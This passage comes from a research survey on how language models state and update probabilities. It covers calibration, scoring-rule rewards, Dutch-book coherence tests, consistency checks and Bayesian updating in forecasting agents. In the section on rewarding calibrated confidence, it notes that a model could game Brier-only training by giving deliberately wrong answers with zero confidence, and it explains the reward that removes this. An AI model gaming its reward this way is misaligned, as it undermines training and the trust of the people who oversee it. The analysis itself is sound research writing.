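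On this view, much research on overconfidence compares the wrong things. A model trained to give its best answer should produce that answer nearly every time, even if the answer has only a 60% chance of being right. Its token probability will then exceed its accuracy, and Wagner and Abend say "the two distributions were never supposed to coincide". They accept that stated probabilities are often badly calibrated too, but attribute this to limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary post-training can improve. Fixing token probabilities, they argue, would require different data or a different training objective.

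### Calibration before and after post-training

The early findings, from 2022 and 2023, concern much weaker models than today's. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether answers were true or false and used the token probabilities of those words as a measure of confidence. They found that models could often identify which questions they could answer correctly. Lin and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in words, with its measured accuracy as the target. OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) showed that the pre-trained model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning from human feedback made them less so. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that, for models trained with such feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities.

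In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why pre-trained models are well calibrated, and extend it from single tokens to whole answers. They drew 50 answers to each question, used a program to group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. Suppose that when this share is 70%, that group's answer is right only 60% of the time. The model could then predict text better by making those answers slightly less likely. Pre-training should already have made such an easy improvement, provided the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed.

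The results of more than 650 experiments, on models with half a billion to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), fit this account. Nearly all the pre-trained models were well calibrated on mathematics and factual questions when they answered directly, and size made little difference. Many post-trained models were overconfident. In one model family, calibration was still fairly good after supervised fine-tuning but became much worse after further training on human preferences. The account predicts this difference because supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training and preference training doesn't.

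Reasoning also disrupted the calibration of sampled answers, sometimes in the other direction. When pre-trained models worked through school mathematics step by step, the most common answer was almost always right, but many runs made mistakes and reached a different one. An answer given in only 60% of runs could therefore be nearly certain to be correct. In forecasting, disagreement between runs may likewise come from reasoning errors as well as from uncertainty about the event.

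### How far the objection to token probabilities holds

There seems to be no direct published reply to Wagner and Abend, but work by Nakkiran and colleagues is partial evidence against them. It shows that probabilities over text can be good estimates of how likely an answer is to be correct, across many models and without special training, but it doesn't show this for forecasts. The mechanism applies to questions like those in the training text, where correct answers are common, and Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect it to hold for questions about popular misconceptions. The training text contains no correct answers about a rate decision made after the data ends.

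The conference abstract of *Express Your Doubts* calls stated probabilities "the only theoretically sound method". This is too strong, and the paper's fuller version makes an exception for a separately trained probability estimator. The exception can include the token probability itself. Suppose a developer takes thousands of resolved questions and trains a model to predict the single token, "Yes" or "No", that matches each outcome. The standard loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. If the event has probability p and the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, the expected loss is

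−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q)

which is lowest at q = p. This loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score, so the training pushes the token probability towards the probability of the event. The model never has to write a number.

A stated "30%" is also a string of tokens. A model that has only been pre-trained tends to answer a request for a percentage with the kind of figure people write in that position, including their round numbers and habitual exaggerations. Wagner and Abend say that asking for a probability makes an accurate figure the right answer. Training still has to reward accuracy, though, and I think either kind of number should be judged by what the training rewarded.

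Token probabilities can also carry useful information even when they can't be used directly. In a medical example from *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, Dixon (2026) describes a model that gives "urgent review" a probability of 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15, for a total of 0.60 on phrases with an urgent meaning. Rewording the prompt might change the split to 0.20 and 0.40 but leave the total the same. A calibrator fitted to other cases might then convert the 0.60 into a 0.51 probability that the patient's condition really is urgent. In his experiments, which used market reports compiled from Federal Reserve data and simulations with known probabilities, figures derived from phrases in this way outperformed the probabilities that the same models printed. However, the order in which he presented the evidence still affected the derived figures,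 and he agrees that the raw probabilities of words are not probabilities of events.

*From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) also found an advantage for token probabilities on a reasoning task. It compared four ways of measuring a model's confidence in small claims, including repeated sampling and a stated score from 0 to 10. Token probabilities from paired multiple-choice questions gave the best overall results on both benchmarks. These results and Dixon's make it hard to always recommend stated figures, but the argument against using an uncorrected token probability from a post-trained model as a forecast remains strong.

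### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If stated figures are only as good as the training behind them, an obvious remedy is to train them with a scoring rule. Damani and colleagues had a model reason, give an answer and then state its confidence q that the answer was correct. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that result. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

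p − [(q−p)² + p(1−p)] = p² − (q−p)²

For any given answer, the model maximizes its average reward by stating a confidence q equal to p, the probability that the answer is right. The average reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which undermines training on the Brier score alone, now earns a reward of 0, while an answer with a 30% chance of being right, stated with 30% confidence, earns 0.09 on average.

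Not every proper scoring rule works in this role. If the logarithmic rule replaced the Brier score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer would again be the better choice. Damani and colleagues prove that the combination works for scoring rules with suitably limited penalties.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The table compares several sources of confidence. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, and guessing would score 0.5. "Calibration error" is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after grouping answers with similar confidence.

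| Source of the confidence figure | Ranking, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, pre-trained model | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Stated, after rewards for correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probability, same model | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Probe, same model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
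| Stated, after the calibration reward | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward reduced accuracy on HotpotQA only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since prompting the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34.

The token probabilities ranked answers best on HotpotQA but were among the worst calibrated. Damani and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to the chain of thought, which usually determines the answer before the model writes it. A calibrator could correct the inflated probabilities, as with the earlier forecaster whose "0.90" meant 0.50. The same model's stated confidence was no better calibrated and ranked answers no better than chance. The advantage that Tian and colleagues found for stated confidence in 2023 therefore doesn't necessarily apply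 to models trained with rewards for correct answers.

All these methods are weakest on unfamiliar questions. On the six other tests, even the calibration reward left an average gap of 21 percentage points. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found a similar problem after training models on mathematics and testing them on factual and other reasoning questions. Training Qwen3-8B with rewards for correctness alone raised its calibration error on such questions from 0.34 to 0.48, while the reward of Damani and colleagues brought it down to 0.22. Lee and Lee's own method, which reduced the error to 0.17, has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It penalises a gap between the two when the answer is right, and any confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong.

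*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier reward with one based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, so that the model learns from a graded measure of uncertainty instead of a single right-or-wrong result. All of this training uses questions with known answers, and most of it has been done on small open models. A model trained this way may learn to estimate how often it gets trivia or algebra right but still estimate poorly how often shipments arrive late.

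### What developers report about current models

There is little public evidence about the calibration of leading commercial models. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the technical reports of nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none gave a calibration figure. The GPT-4 report included one in 2023, but later releases didn't continue the practice. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense present their review as an illustration that may have missed isolated cases.

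They also point out that good calibration in one kind of number doesn't guarantee good calibration in another, so anyone testing a model should specify which kind they are measuring. Users normally see only the text, so the stated probability is the important one for them. Prophet Arena tests this number. The model gives a probability and a written rationale for each proposition, and Yang and colleagues score only the probability.

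They also describe how an average score can hide the danger of extreme probabilities. A forecaster that always says 0% or 100% and is wrong once in a hundred times has an excellent Brier score of 0.01. But an investor who takes its forecasts at face value and bets all her money on each one will lose everything the first time it is wrong.

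## Whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another

Suppose the shipper asks a model how likely her consignment is to be late and gets 30%. In a new session she asks how likely it is to arrive on time and gets 60%, which implies a 40% chance of lateness. Either estimate could be reasonable alone, but they can't both be right. If cover costs 20 and a delay would cost her 60, she should buy cover only when the chance of delay is above one third, so the first answer implies she should go without it and the second implies she should buy it.

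A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability, meaning that a single distribution over the possible outcomes could produce them all. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that a model that always reports 70% confidence can be perfectly calibrated, even though it would give 70% to each of two mutually exclusive answers. Coherence concerns probabilities based on the same evidence, not how they should change with new evidence.

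### Dutch books

The classic test of coherence treats each probability as the price of a contract that pays 1 if the event happens, and assumes the forecaster will buy or sell at that price. If the forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the opposite event 0.5, a bettor can sell the forecaster both contracts for 1.10 and will have to pay out exactly 1, whichever happens. A set of bets that makes a profit in every possible outcome is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that a finite set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that this makes the test complete, meaning that no other test can show a set of answers to be incoherent if it allows no Dutch book.

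One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If all the prices come from one distribution, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets, so no combination can make a profit in every outcome. The other half is that a Dutch book always exists against incoherent prices. A computer can find the most profitable one by linear programming.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. At these prices, a bettor can buy a third of a contract on each narrow range and sell a third of a contract on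 the wide one, making 0.0334/3, or 0.01113, per unit staked. She keeps this profit whatever the stock does, because her winnings cover what she owes if the return lands in either narrow range, and she owes nothing if it lands outside both.

The same number measures how far the answers are from the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Raising the first two figures by 0.01113 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them add up, and no smaller adjustment would. Andrews and Sarkar prove that the largest guaranteed profit always equals this distance.

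Incoherence also makes forecasts somewhat less accurate. Replacing the 0.6 and 0.5 above with 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the sum of the two squared differences from 0.410 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.610 to 0.605 if it doesn't. For every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower sum in every outcome. The gain is small, though, and it applies only to the set as a whole. When the event happens, the forecast of 0.55 is worse than the original 0.6.

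### An experiment with stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 100 stock-days (one stock on one trading day) between August and December 2025. They gave each model the stock's previous 60 daily returns but not the company's name. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain ones, and asked about each event in a separate session. Across all variants of the experiment, they collected 365,100 answers.

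The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025. It allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.0021 per unit staked. The profit was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. Rounding alone could produce a profit of at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.1994, about a hundred times as much. On average, at least one of its 14 figures would have had to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent.

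The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.1966 to 0.2157, probably because daily stock returns are hard to predict. The rankings by coherence and accuracy still largely agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed in coherence by more than chance would explain, but only 32 did in accuracy. Some of the models had training data that extended past the test dates, which may have improved their Brier scores. Coherence isn't affected in the same way, because a model that had memorised the outcomes would be perfectly coherent.

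### Linked events, stray remarks and grouped questions

The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B. Adding questions that linked two stocks, such as whether both would fall sharply on the same day, raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024 on average. Adding events can never lower this measure, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Sets with tighter logical links were still less coherent, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days.

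Irrelevant remarks had larger effects. The researchers inserted one of seven short notes from the user, and most of them made the answers significantly less coherent, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten. Even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" and a remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% reduced coherence. It fell most when the user reported a gut feeling that the probability was around 70% or expressed optimism. Optimism might conceivably be evidence about the stock, but the answers should still be consistent with one another.

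A number like 70% could make the model's probabilities add up to more than 1. Suppose the model would otherwise give the four ranges probabilities of 0.16, 0.34, 0.34 and 0.16, and the remark pulls each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70. The answers become 0.214, 0.376, 0.376 and 0.214, which add up to 1.18. The user asks about only one range, so she sees a single plausible figure and cannot notice the shift.

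Relevant information could also make the answers much less coherent. Adding a news headline about the company had this effect, and so did telling the model to count how many of the 60 returns fell in each range and start from those proportions. Giving it the finished counts made the answers more coherent. The reason may be miscounting. In the worked example, the three figures are 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60 to four decimal places, so the model had probably counted the returns and made a mistake, since the third figure should be the sum of the first two, 47/60.

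Andrews and Sarkar then put several questions into one prompt. Asking about an event and its opposite together reduced incoherence, but pairing events with looser logical connections increased it. When the prompt contained all 14 events, incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding would produce. Since 95% of the answers were identical in all five repetitions, random variation between runs was not the main cause of the original failures, and averaging the five helped only a little.

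### Consistency checks on forecasting questions

Stock ranges are useful because their logical relations are known exactly. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten checks to ordinary forecasting questions, using a program to write the related questions. They wanted to assess forecasts before the outcomes are known, and they also built a set of 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028.

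They too measure incoherence by a guaranteed profit, but they give more weight to errors near 0 and 1. Giving an event 0.89 and its opposite 0.01 counts as more than five times as bad as giving them 0.5 and 0.6, although each pair's sum is off from 1 by 0.10. They counted a check as failed if the violation was at least as large as the one for 0.5 and 0.6. The table shows how often o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, failed five of the checks on questions from forecasting websites. The last two columns give the correlation between violations of the check and the Brier score across all the forecasters tested.

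| Check | Requirement | o1-mini failures | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Same probability for a reworded question | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
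| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |

Consistency on the conditional check predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but on the news questions, models that did better on the negation check tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the correlation arises because better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. All the models they tested are now old.

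They also tried to make forecasts more accurate by making them more consistent. Their program asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions, computed a consistent set of answers from its replies, and used those answers as the forecasts. The forecasts became more consistent on the check the program used, but they did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation and paraphrase checks by answering 50% to every question.

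Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) by using the reasoning behind the probabilities. For each ForecastBench question, a model wrote its opposite, a full set of alternatives, and broader and narrower versions. GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, answered each question separately and explained its reasoning. The researchers trained a small model to read all the answers and explanations and revise the probabilities. This improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and cut inconsistency by 82–90%, depending on the kind.

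Adjusting the probabilities to a nearby consistent set, without any reasoning, removed every contradiction but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. The trained model improved it by about as little, 2.7%, when the researchers withheld the explanations. An untrained model asked to reconcile the forecasts made them perfectly consistent but 4% less accurate. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from evidence in the explanations. One search may find a poll that another missed, and a contradiction between two forecasts is a sign that some of the evidence behind them should be rechecked.

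### How the choice of number affects coherence

Asking related questions together doesn't always help. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a "typed-decision model" from the company TypeSafe that returns a probability directly instead of writing text. The test used 160 classification problems based on pairs of sentences or medical research passages, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which is correct. Jev was asked ten questions about each problem, such as whether the label is "neutral" and whether it is not "neutral".

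The sum of Jev's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. Its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14. When all ten questions were in one request, the average difference for a statement and its negation was still 0.064. GPT-OSS-120B writes out reasoning before it answers, so it can work out how 14 events relate, while Jev may treat each question separately even within one request. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's design, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

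Li and colleagues compared Jev with Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model run without reasoning. For a statement and its negation, the sum of Qwen's stated probabilities differed from 1 by 0.122, and the sum of its token probabilities by 0.293. The errors also went in opposite directions. The token probabilities favoured "no" for both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while the stated probabilities favoured "yes" for both in 47 pairs and "no" for both in only 10. Both sets of probabilities come from the same network, so at least part of the incoherence comes from the method of reading them.

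Matta and colleagues point out that a contradiction shows only that the model's underlying beliefs are incoherent, that the chosen number doesn't reflect them, or both. They asked a Qwen reasoning model two-step questions 16 times each and used the share of matching answers as its confidence. The model should be at least as confident about the second step, when given the answer to the first, as about the whole question. In 31% of cases, it was less confident. Its stated confidence broke this rule only 4.9% of the time, but mainly because it was nearly always close to 100% and so was seldom higher for the whole question than for the second step.

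### Incoherence in people

In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) found that early models made systematic errors much like those of people. They asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. One test checked whether P(A) + P(B but not A) equals P(A or B). The left side tended to be too high, as it does for people.

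One proposed explanation for this inconsistency is the Bayesian sampler, a psychological model in which people imagine a few cases and then shift the result towards the middle. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.50, made up of two parts with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.20. If the forecaster moves each number a fifth of the way towards 0.50, it reports 0.34 and 0.26 for the parts, which add up to 0.60, but still reports 0.50 for the whole. The same shift leaves an event and its opposite adding up to 1. The larger models showed smaller errors, though none was fully coherent. The resemblance to people doesn't hold for every later model and type of probability. For example, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities for the three labels added up to only 0.71.

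*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that GPT-5's probabilities were far more coherent than people's. The people were 553 Americans who, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, judged the chances that Trump or Biden would win various states. For a single state, the sum of a person's probabilities for the two candidates differed from 1 by 0.248 on average, compared with 0.00004 for GPT-5. People rated a combination of two results as more likely than one of those results alone in 58.5% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8%.

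The comparison gave GPT-5 an advantage because each prompt included its last seven questions and answers. The six questions about single states came first, so it could always see its earlier figure for the other candidate. The study still shows how incoherent ordinary human judgments can be, but the participants were members of the public giving first impressions, and superforecasters might well do better.

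### From incoherence to "no judgment"

A sceptic could argue that the model has no view about tomorrow's stock return and only produces a plausible number for each prompt. If it had a view, it would use it to answer all 14 questions and the answers would fit together, but they don't. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) even proposes bounded Dutch books as a definition of understanding for language models.

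The argument is too strong, because it would also imply that many of the 553 Americans had no opinion about who would win the states they were asked about. Incoherence can also have other causes. A clerk who counts 24, 23 and 49 returns has made a mistake while following a sensible method of estimation. GPT-OSS-120B gave almost perfectly coherent answers when it saw all the events together, so much of its failure must come from being asked about them in separate sessions.

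A model that sees all 14 events at once could give coherent probabilities without knowing anything about stocks, by inventing four numbers that add up to 1 and getting the rest by addition. Separate chats are a weak excuse for incoherence, because a forecaster that counted the 60 returns correctly would give coherent answers without remembering its earlier ones. *From Prompts to Posteriors* therefore treats coherence within one chat as a weaker requirement than coherence across independent chats.

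Coherence is poor evidence of good judgment. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent. In the test by Li and colleagues, a forecaster that gives every label a probability of 1/3 without reading the problem is also perfectly coherent.

The sceptic can therefore claim that the models tested do not draw their separate answers from one fixed distribution, and that a remark about coffee can change a forecast. Both are good reasons to check figures from different sessions before combining them. The defender can claim that at least one model can make its forecasts consistent when shown how the events are related, and that more coherent models have generally been more accurate. Whether a model must be coherent to have credences at all is a separate question. The shipper can avoid contradictory answers by asking for both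 probabilities in one prompt, but that won't tell her whether 30% or 40% was the better estimate.

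## Conditional forecasts and updating on new evidence

A forecaster might say in January that there is a 20% chance the central bank will cut rates in March. Speeches, inflation figures and rumours that come out before the meeting may each be a reason to change that estimate, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change.

### Bayes' rule and predictable drift

Let A be the event and E a piece of evidence. There are two ways to write the probability that both occur, so P(E) × P(A given E) = P(A) × P(E given A). The same holds with "not A" in place of A. Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(E):

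P(A given E) / P(not A given E) = [P(A) / P(not A)] × [P(E given A) / P(E given not A)]

The odds of the event after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

Suppose the bank's governor hints at a cut before 60% of the meetings that end in one and before 20% of the others. The prior odds of a cut are 0.20/0.80, or 1/4. A hint has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2, or 3, so it raises the odds to 3/4 and the probability to 3/7, or 43%. If the governor doesn't hint, the ratio is 0.4/0.8, or 1/2, so the odds fall to 1/8 and the probability to 1/9, or 11%. Counting meetings gives the same answers. Out of 100 meetings, 20 end in a cut, and the governor hints before 12 of those. The other 80 don't end in a cut, and the governor hints before 16 of those. So 12 of the 28 meetings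 with a hint end in a cut, and so do 8 of the 72 without one.

Before the governor speaks, the forecaster expects a hint with probability 0.28. Her later forecast will average 0.28 × 3/7 + 0.72 × 1/9 = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20, the same as her current forecast. The two always match because the terms in the sum are P(A and E) and P(A and not E), which add up to P(A). Her forecast has a 72% chance of falling by about 9 points and a 28% chance of rising by about 23 points, and these changes balance exactly. If she expected it to rise by 5 points on average, she should raise it by 5 points now. Mathematicians call a sequence with no predictable drift a martingale. Predictable drift is a sign of error, but it doesn't show whether the earlier or the later forecasts are wrong.

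*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) takes a similar rule from Augenblick and Rabin for how much forecasts should move. Uncertainty is defined as p(1−p), and movement as the squared change in p. If a forecast p changes by d, and d averages zero, then the average of (p+d)(1−p−d) is p(1−p) minus the average of d². Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty. Both are about 0.020 in the hint example. Uncertainty can't fall below zero, so the total movement of forecasts that start at 50% should average at most 0.25. A higher average means the forecaster is over-reacting.

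### What "updating" means for a model

The simplest way to update a model's forecast is to add the news to the prompt. The network doesn't change, so a new chat without the news returns the old forecast. A scaffold can instead keep a record of the forecast and the reasons for it, and have the model revise the record as evidence comes in. It can also start over with a new search, but then the forecast may change only because the search returned different articles. Developers can retrain the network on later text, but this changes its answers to many questions at once and makes it hard to trace a change to any one piece of news.

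None of these methods applies Bayes' rule unless someone programs it in. Some researchers have argued that pre-training teaches models to approximate the rule when they read a prompt. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this on simple artificial data and found that the models' predictions drifted in predictable ways. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review, concludes that language models pass such tests only partly, and notes that the order of the examples in a prompt affects their predictions. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent observations makes no difference because the rule multiplies their likelihood ratios.

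### An agent that keeps a record of its forecast

*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent built around such a record. The agent starts with the question, a cutoff date and a reference figure, either the market price or the base rate for questions of that type. In a single reply, the model updates the record and chooses its next action. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open, and the model must explain any change in the probability. The action may be a web search, a page visit, a data request or the final forecast. The scaffold carries out the action, filters out material from after the cutoff date, adds the result to the history and runs the model again, for at most ten steps. The scaffold then averages the forecasts from five independent runs.

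Murphy follows one run on whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The probability started at 50% and fell to 5% after a search, on the grounds that renaming attempts usually fail. It jumped to 65% when the model read that the president had signed an executive order and that Google Maps had changed its label, and it stayed there through several inconclusive searches. The model finally submitted 28%, because the site seemed to use fixed map images that take years to update. The name did not appear in time. The other four runs did not account for the fixed images, and the average forecast was 57%.

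Bayes' rule can be used to check these jumps. Going from 5% to 65% multiplies the odds by about 35, so the order and Google's change would have to be about 35 times as likely if WorldAtlas was about to follow as if it wasn't. That seems far too much, since both would have happened whatever WorldAtlas was planning. The final drop divided the odds by about five, and Murphy attributes it to concerns the model already had, not to a new search result. The total movement was 0.70, while the average across runs should be at most 0.25. A single run may exceed the average for good reasons, but an agent whose forecasts often moved this much would be overreacting.

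The agent did better overall than in this run. Murphy tested it with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025, after the events had happened. It scored 73.3 on the Brier Index, against 69.9 for a program that gave the market price or the base rate without using a language model. A later check flagged 1.5% of the search results that reached the agent as containing information from after the cutoff.

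Removing the record lowered the score by 3.0 points with Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 2.0 with the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-5.4, removing it raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Nearly all of the record's benefit came from market questions. On these, the Gemini 3.1 Pro agent scored 84.2 with the record and 78.9 without it, while repeating the market price in its prompt would have scored 81.5. The record also reduced the typical spread across the agent's five runs from 9 percentage points to 3. One likely reason is that the record keeps the model from neglecting good information it already has when it reads many new articles.

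If so, the older material should matter little once the record exists, and some evidence supports this. When Murphy's agent kept only the latest record and search result, it scored 2.4 points higher on 92 questions, though the difference could be chance. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lets the model decide when to write up its findings, after which the scaffold deletes everything but the question and the record. With no extra training, this improved the Brier score of Qwen3.6-35B, a mid-sized open model, from 0.221 to 0.193 on 126 Polymarket questions. Further training, in which another model graded the reasoning and marked down unsupported jumps in probability, brought the score to 0.147, compared with 0.134 for market prices.

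Murphy also tried a version that applies Bayes' rule explicitly. For each batch of search results, a model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and how typical they would be if it weren't. The program added 0.5 to each rating and divided the first by the second to get the likelihood ratio. It then raised the ratio to a power, 0.35 in the best version, because successive searches often turn up the same facts, which the program would otherwise count repeatedly. Ratings of 6 and 2 give a ratio of 2.6, which the power reduces to 1.4, so a forecast of 20% would rise to 26%.

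On 80 questions, the best version of this method scored 65.7 on the Brier Index (higher is better), compared with 70.4 when the model used its own judgment to revise the probability from the same evidence and 63.1 when it ignored the evidence. Murphy chose the power using the same 80 questions, so the method would probably do worse on new ones. Bayes' rule is correct, but the accuracy of its answer depends on the likelihoods, and a rating of how typical some articles look is a poor substitute for them.

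### Learning from a user's choices

It is hard to say exactly how far a news article should move a forecast. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using a task whose ideal answer they could compute. A model acts as a booking assistant for a simulated user whose preferences it isn't given. In each of five rounds, it sees the departure times, durations, stops and prices of three flights, recommends one, and is then told which one the user wanted. An ideal assistant starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule after each round to rule out those who would have chosen differently.

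The researchers then trained three open models in two ways. In one, the models learned from an all-knowing assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, which Qiu and colleagues call Bayesian teaching, they learned from the ideal Bayesian assistant, including its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations on new sets of flights, where guessing would get 33%.

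| Assistant | After round 1 | After round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B, taught with correct choices | 50 | 61 |
| Gemma 2 9B, taught by the Bayesian assistant | 57 | 76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
| Human participants | 39 | 47 |
| Ideal Bayesian assistant | 58 | 81 |

The original Gemma model learned nothing from four further rounds. Training it to imitate a Bayesian assistant, which was often wrong, helped more than training it on choices that were always correct. After one round, the evidence may fit dozens of possible users, so nobody could work out the correct flight from it. Training on correct choices therefore teaches the model to make recommendations that the evidence doesn't support, while the Bayesian assistant's guesses always follow from what the model has seen.

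The training carried over to other tasks. The Gemma model taught by the Bayesian assistant was trained only on flight choices, but it chose the right hotel 66% of the time, up from 37%, and the right product in an online shop 73% of the time, up from 54%. This training hasn't been shown to improve forecasts of public events, where the evidence is far messier than in a choice between three flights.

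*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models more closely. The Bayesian-taught Gemma gave the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, and the one taught with correct choices did so 69% of the time. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Bayesian-taught model was wrong, it put an average probability of 52% on the ideal assistant's second choice and 17% on its last, compared with 48% and 26% for the other model. The researchers could also read estimates of the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. Transferring these estimates from the Bayesian-taught model to the other brought the second model's recommendations closer to the ideal.

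### Responses to news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* uses a test called *EvolveCast* to compare how models and human forecasters respond to real news. The test has 1,613 pairs of Metaculus questions and news articles, and asks a model for a forecast before and after it reads the headline. The researchers compare the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community's forecast over the same period. The best of six small models matched the direction of the community's change (up, down or none) only 35% of the time, and the models' changes were generally too small.

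Part of this failure may come from the method. The models answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which can hardly show a rise of 2 percentage points, while any movement in the community forecast counted as a change. The community may also have been reacting to something other than the selected headline. When the researchers asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, the best score rose to 49%. That model's score fell to 44% when it was given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so the test is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. But Murphy's results also suggest that accumulating articles in a prompt is a poor way to update.

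Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, found that news improved models' forecasts on average but sometimes made the models anchor on rumours, give recent events too much weight, or lose track of the question's definitions. If a rumour is almost as likely to circulate when an event won't happen as when it will, its likelihood ratio is near 1 and it should barely change the forecast.

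### Measuring drift

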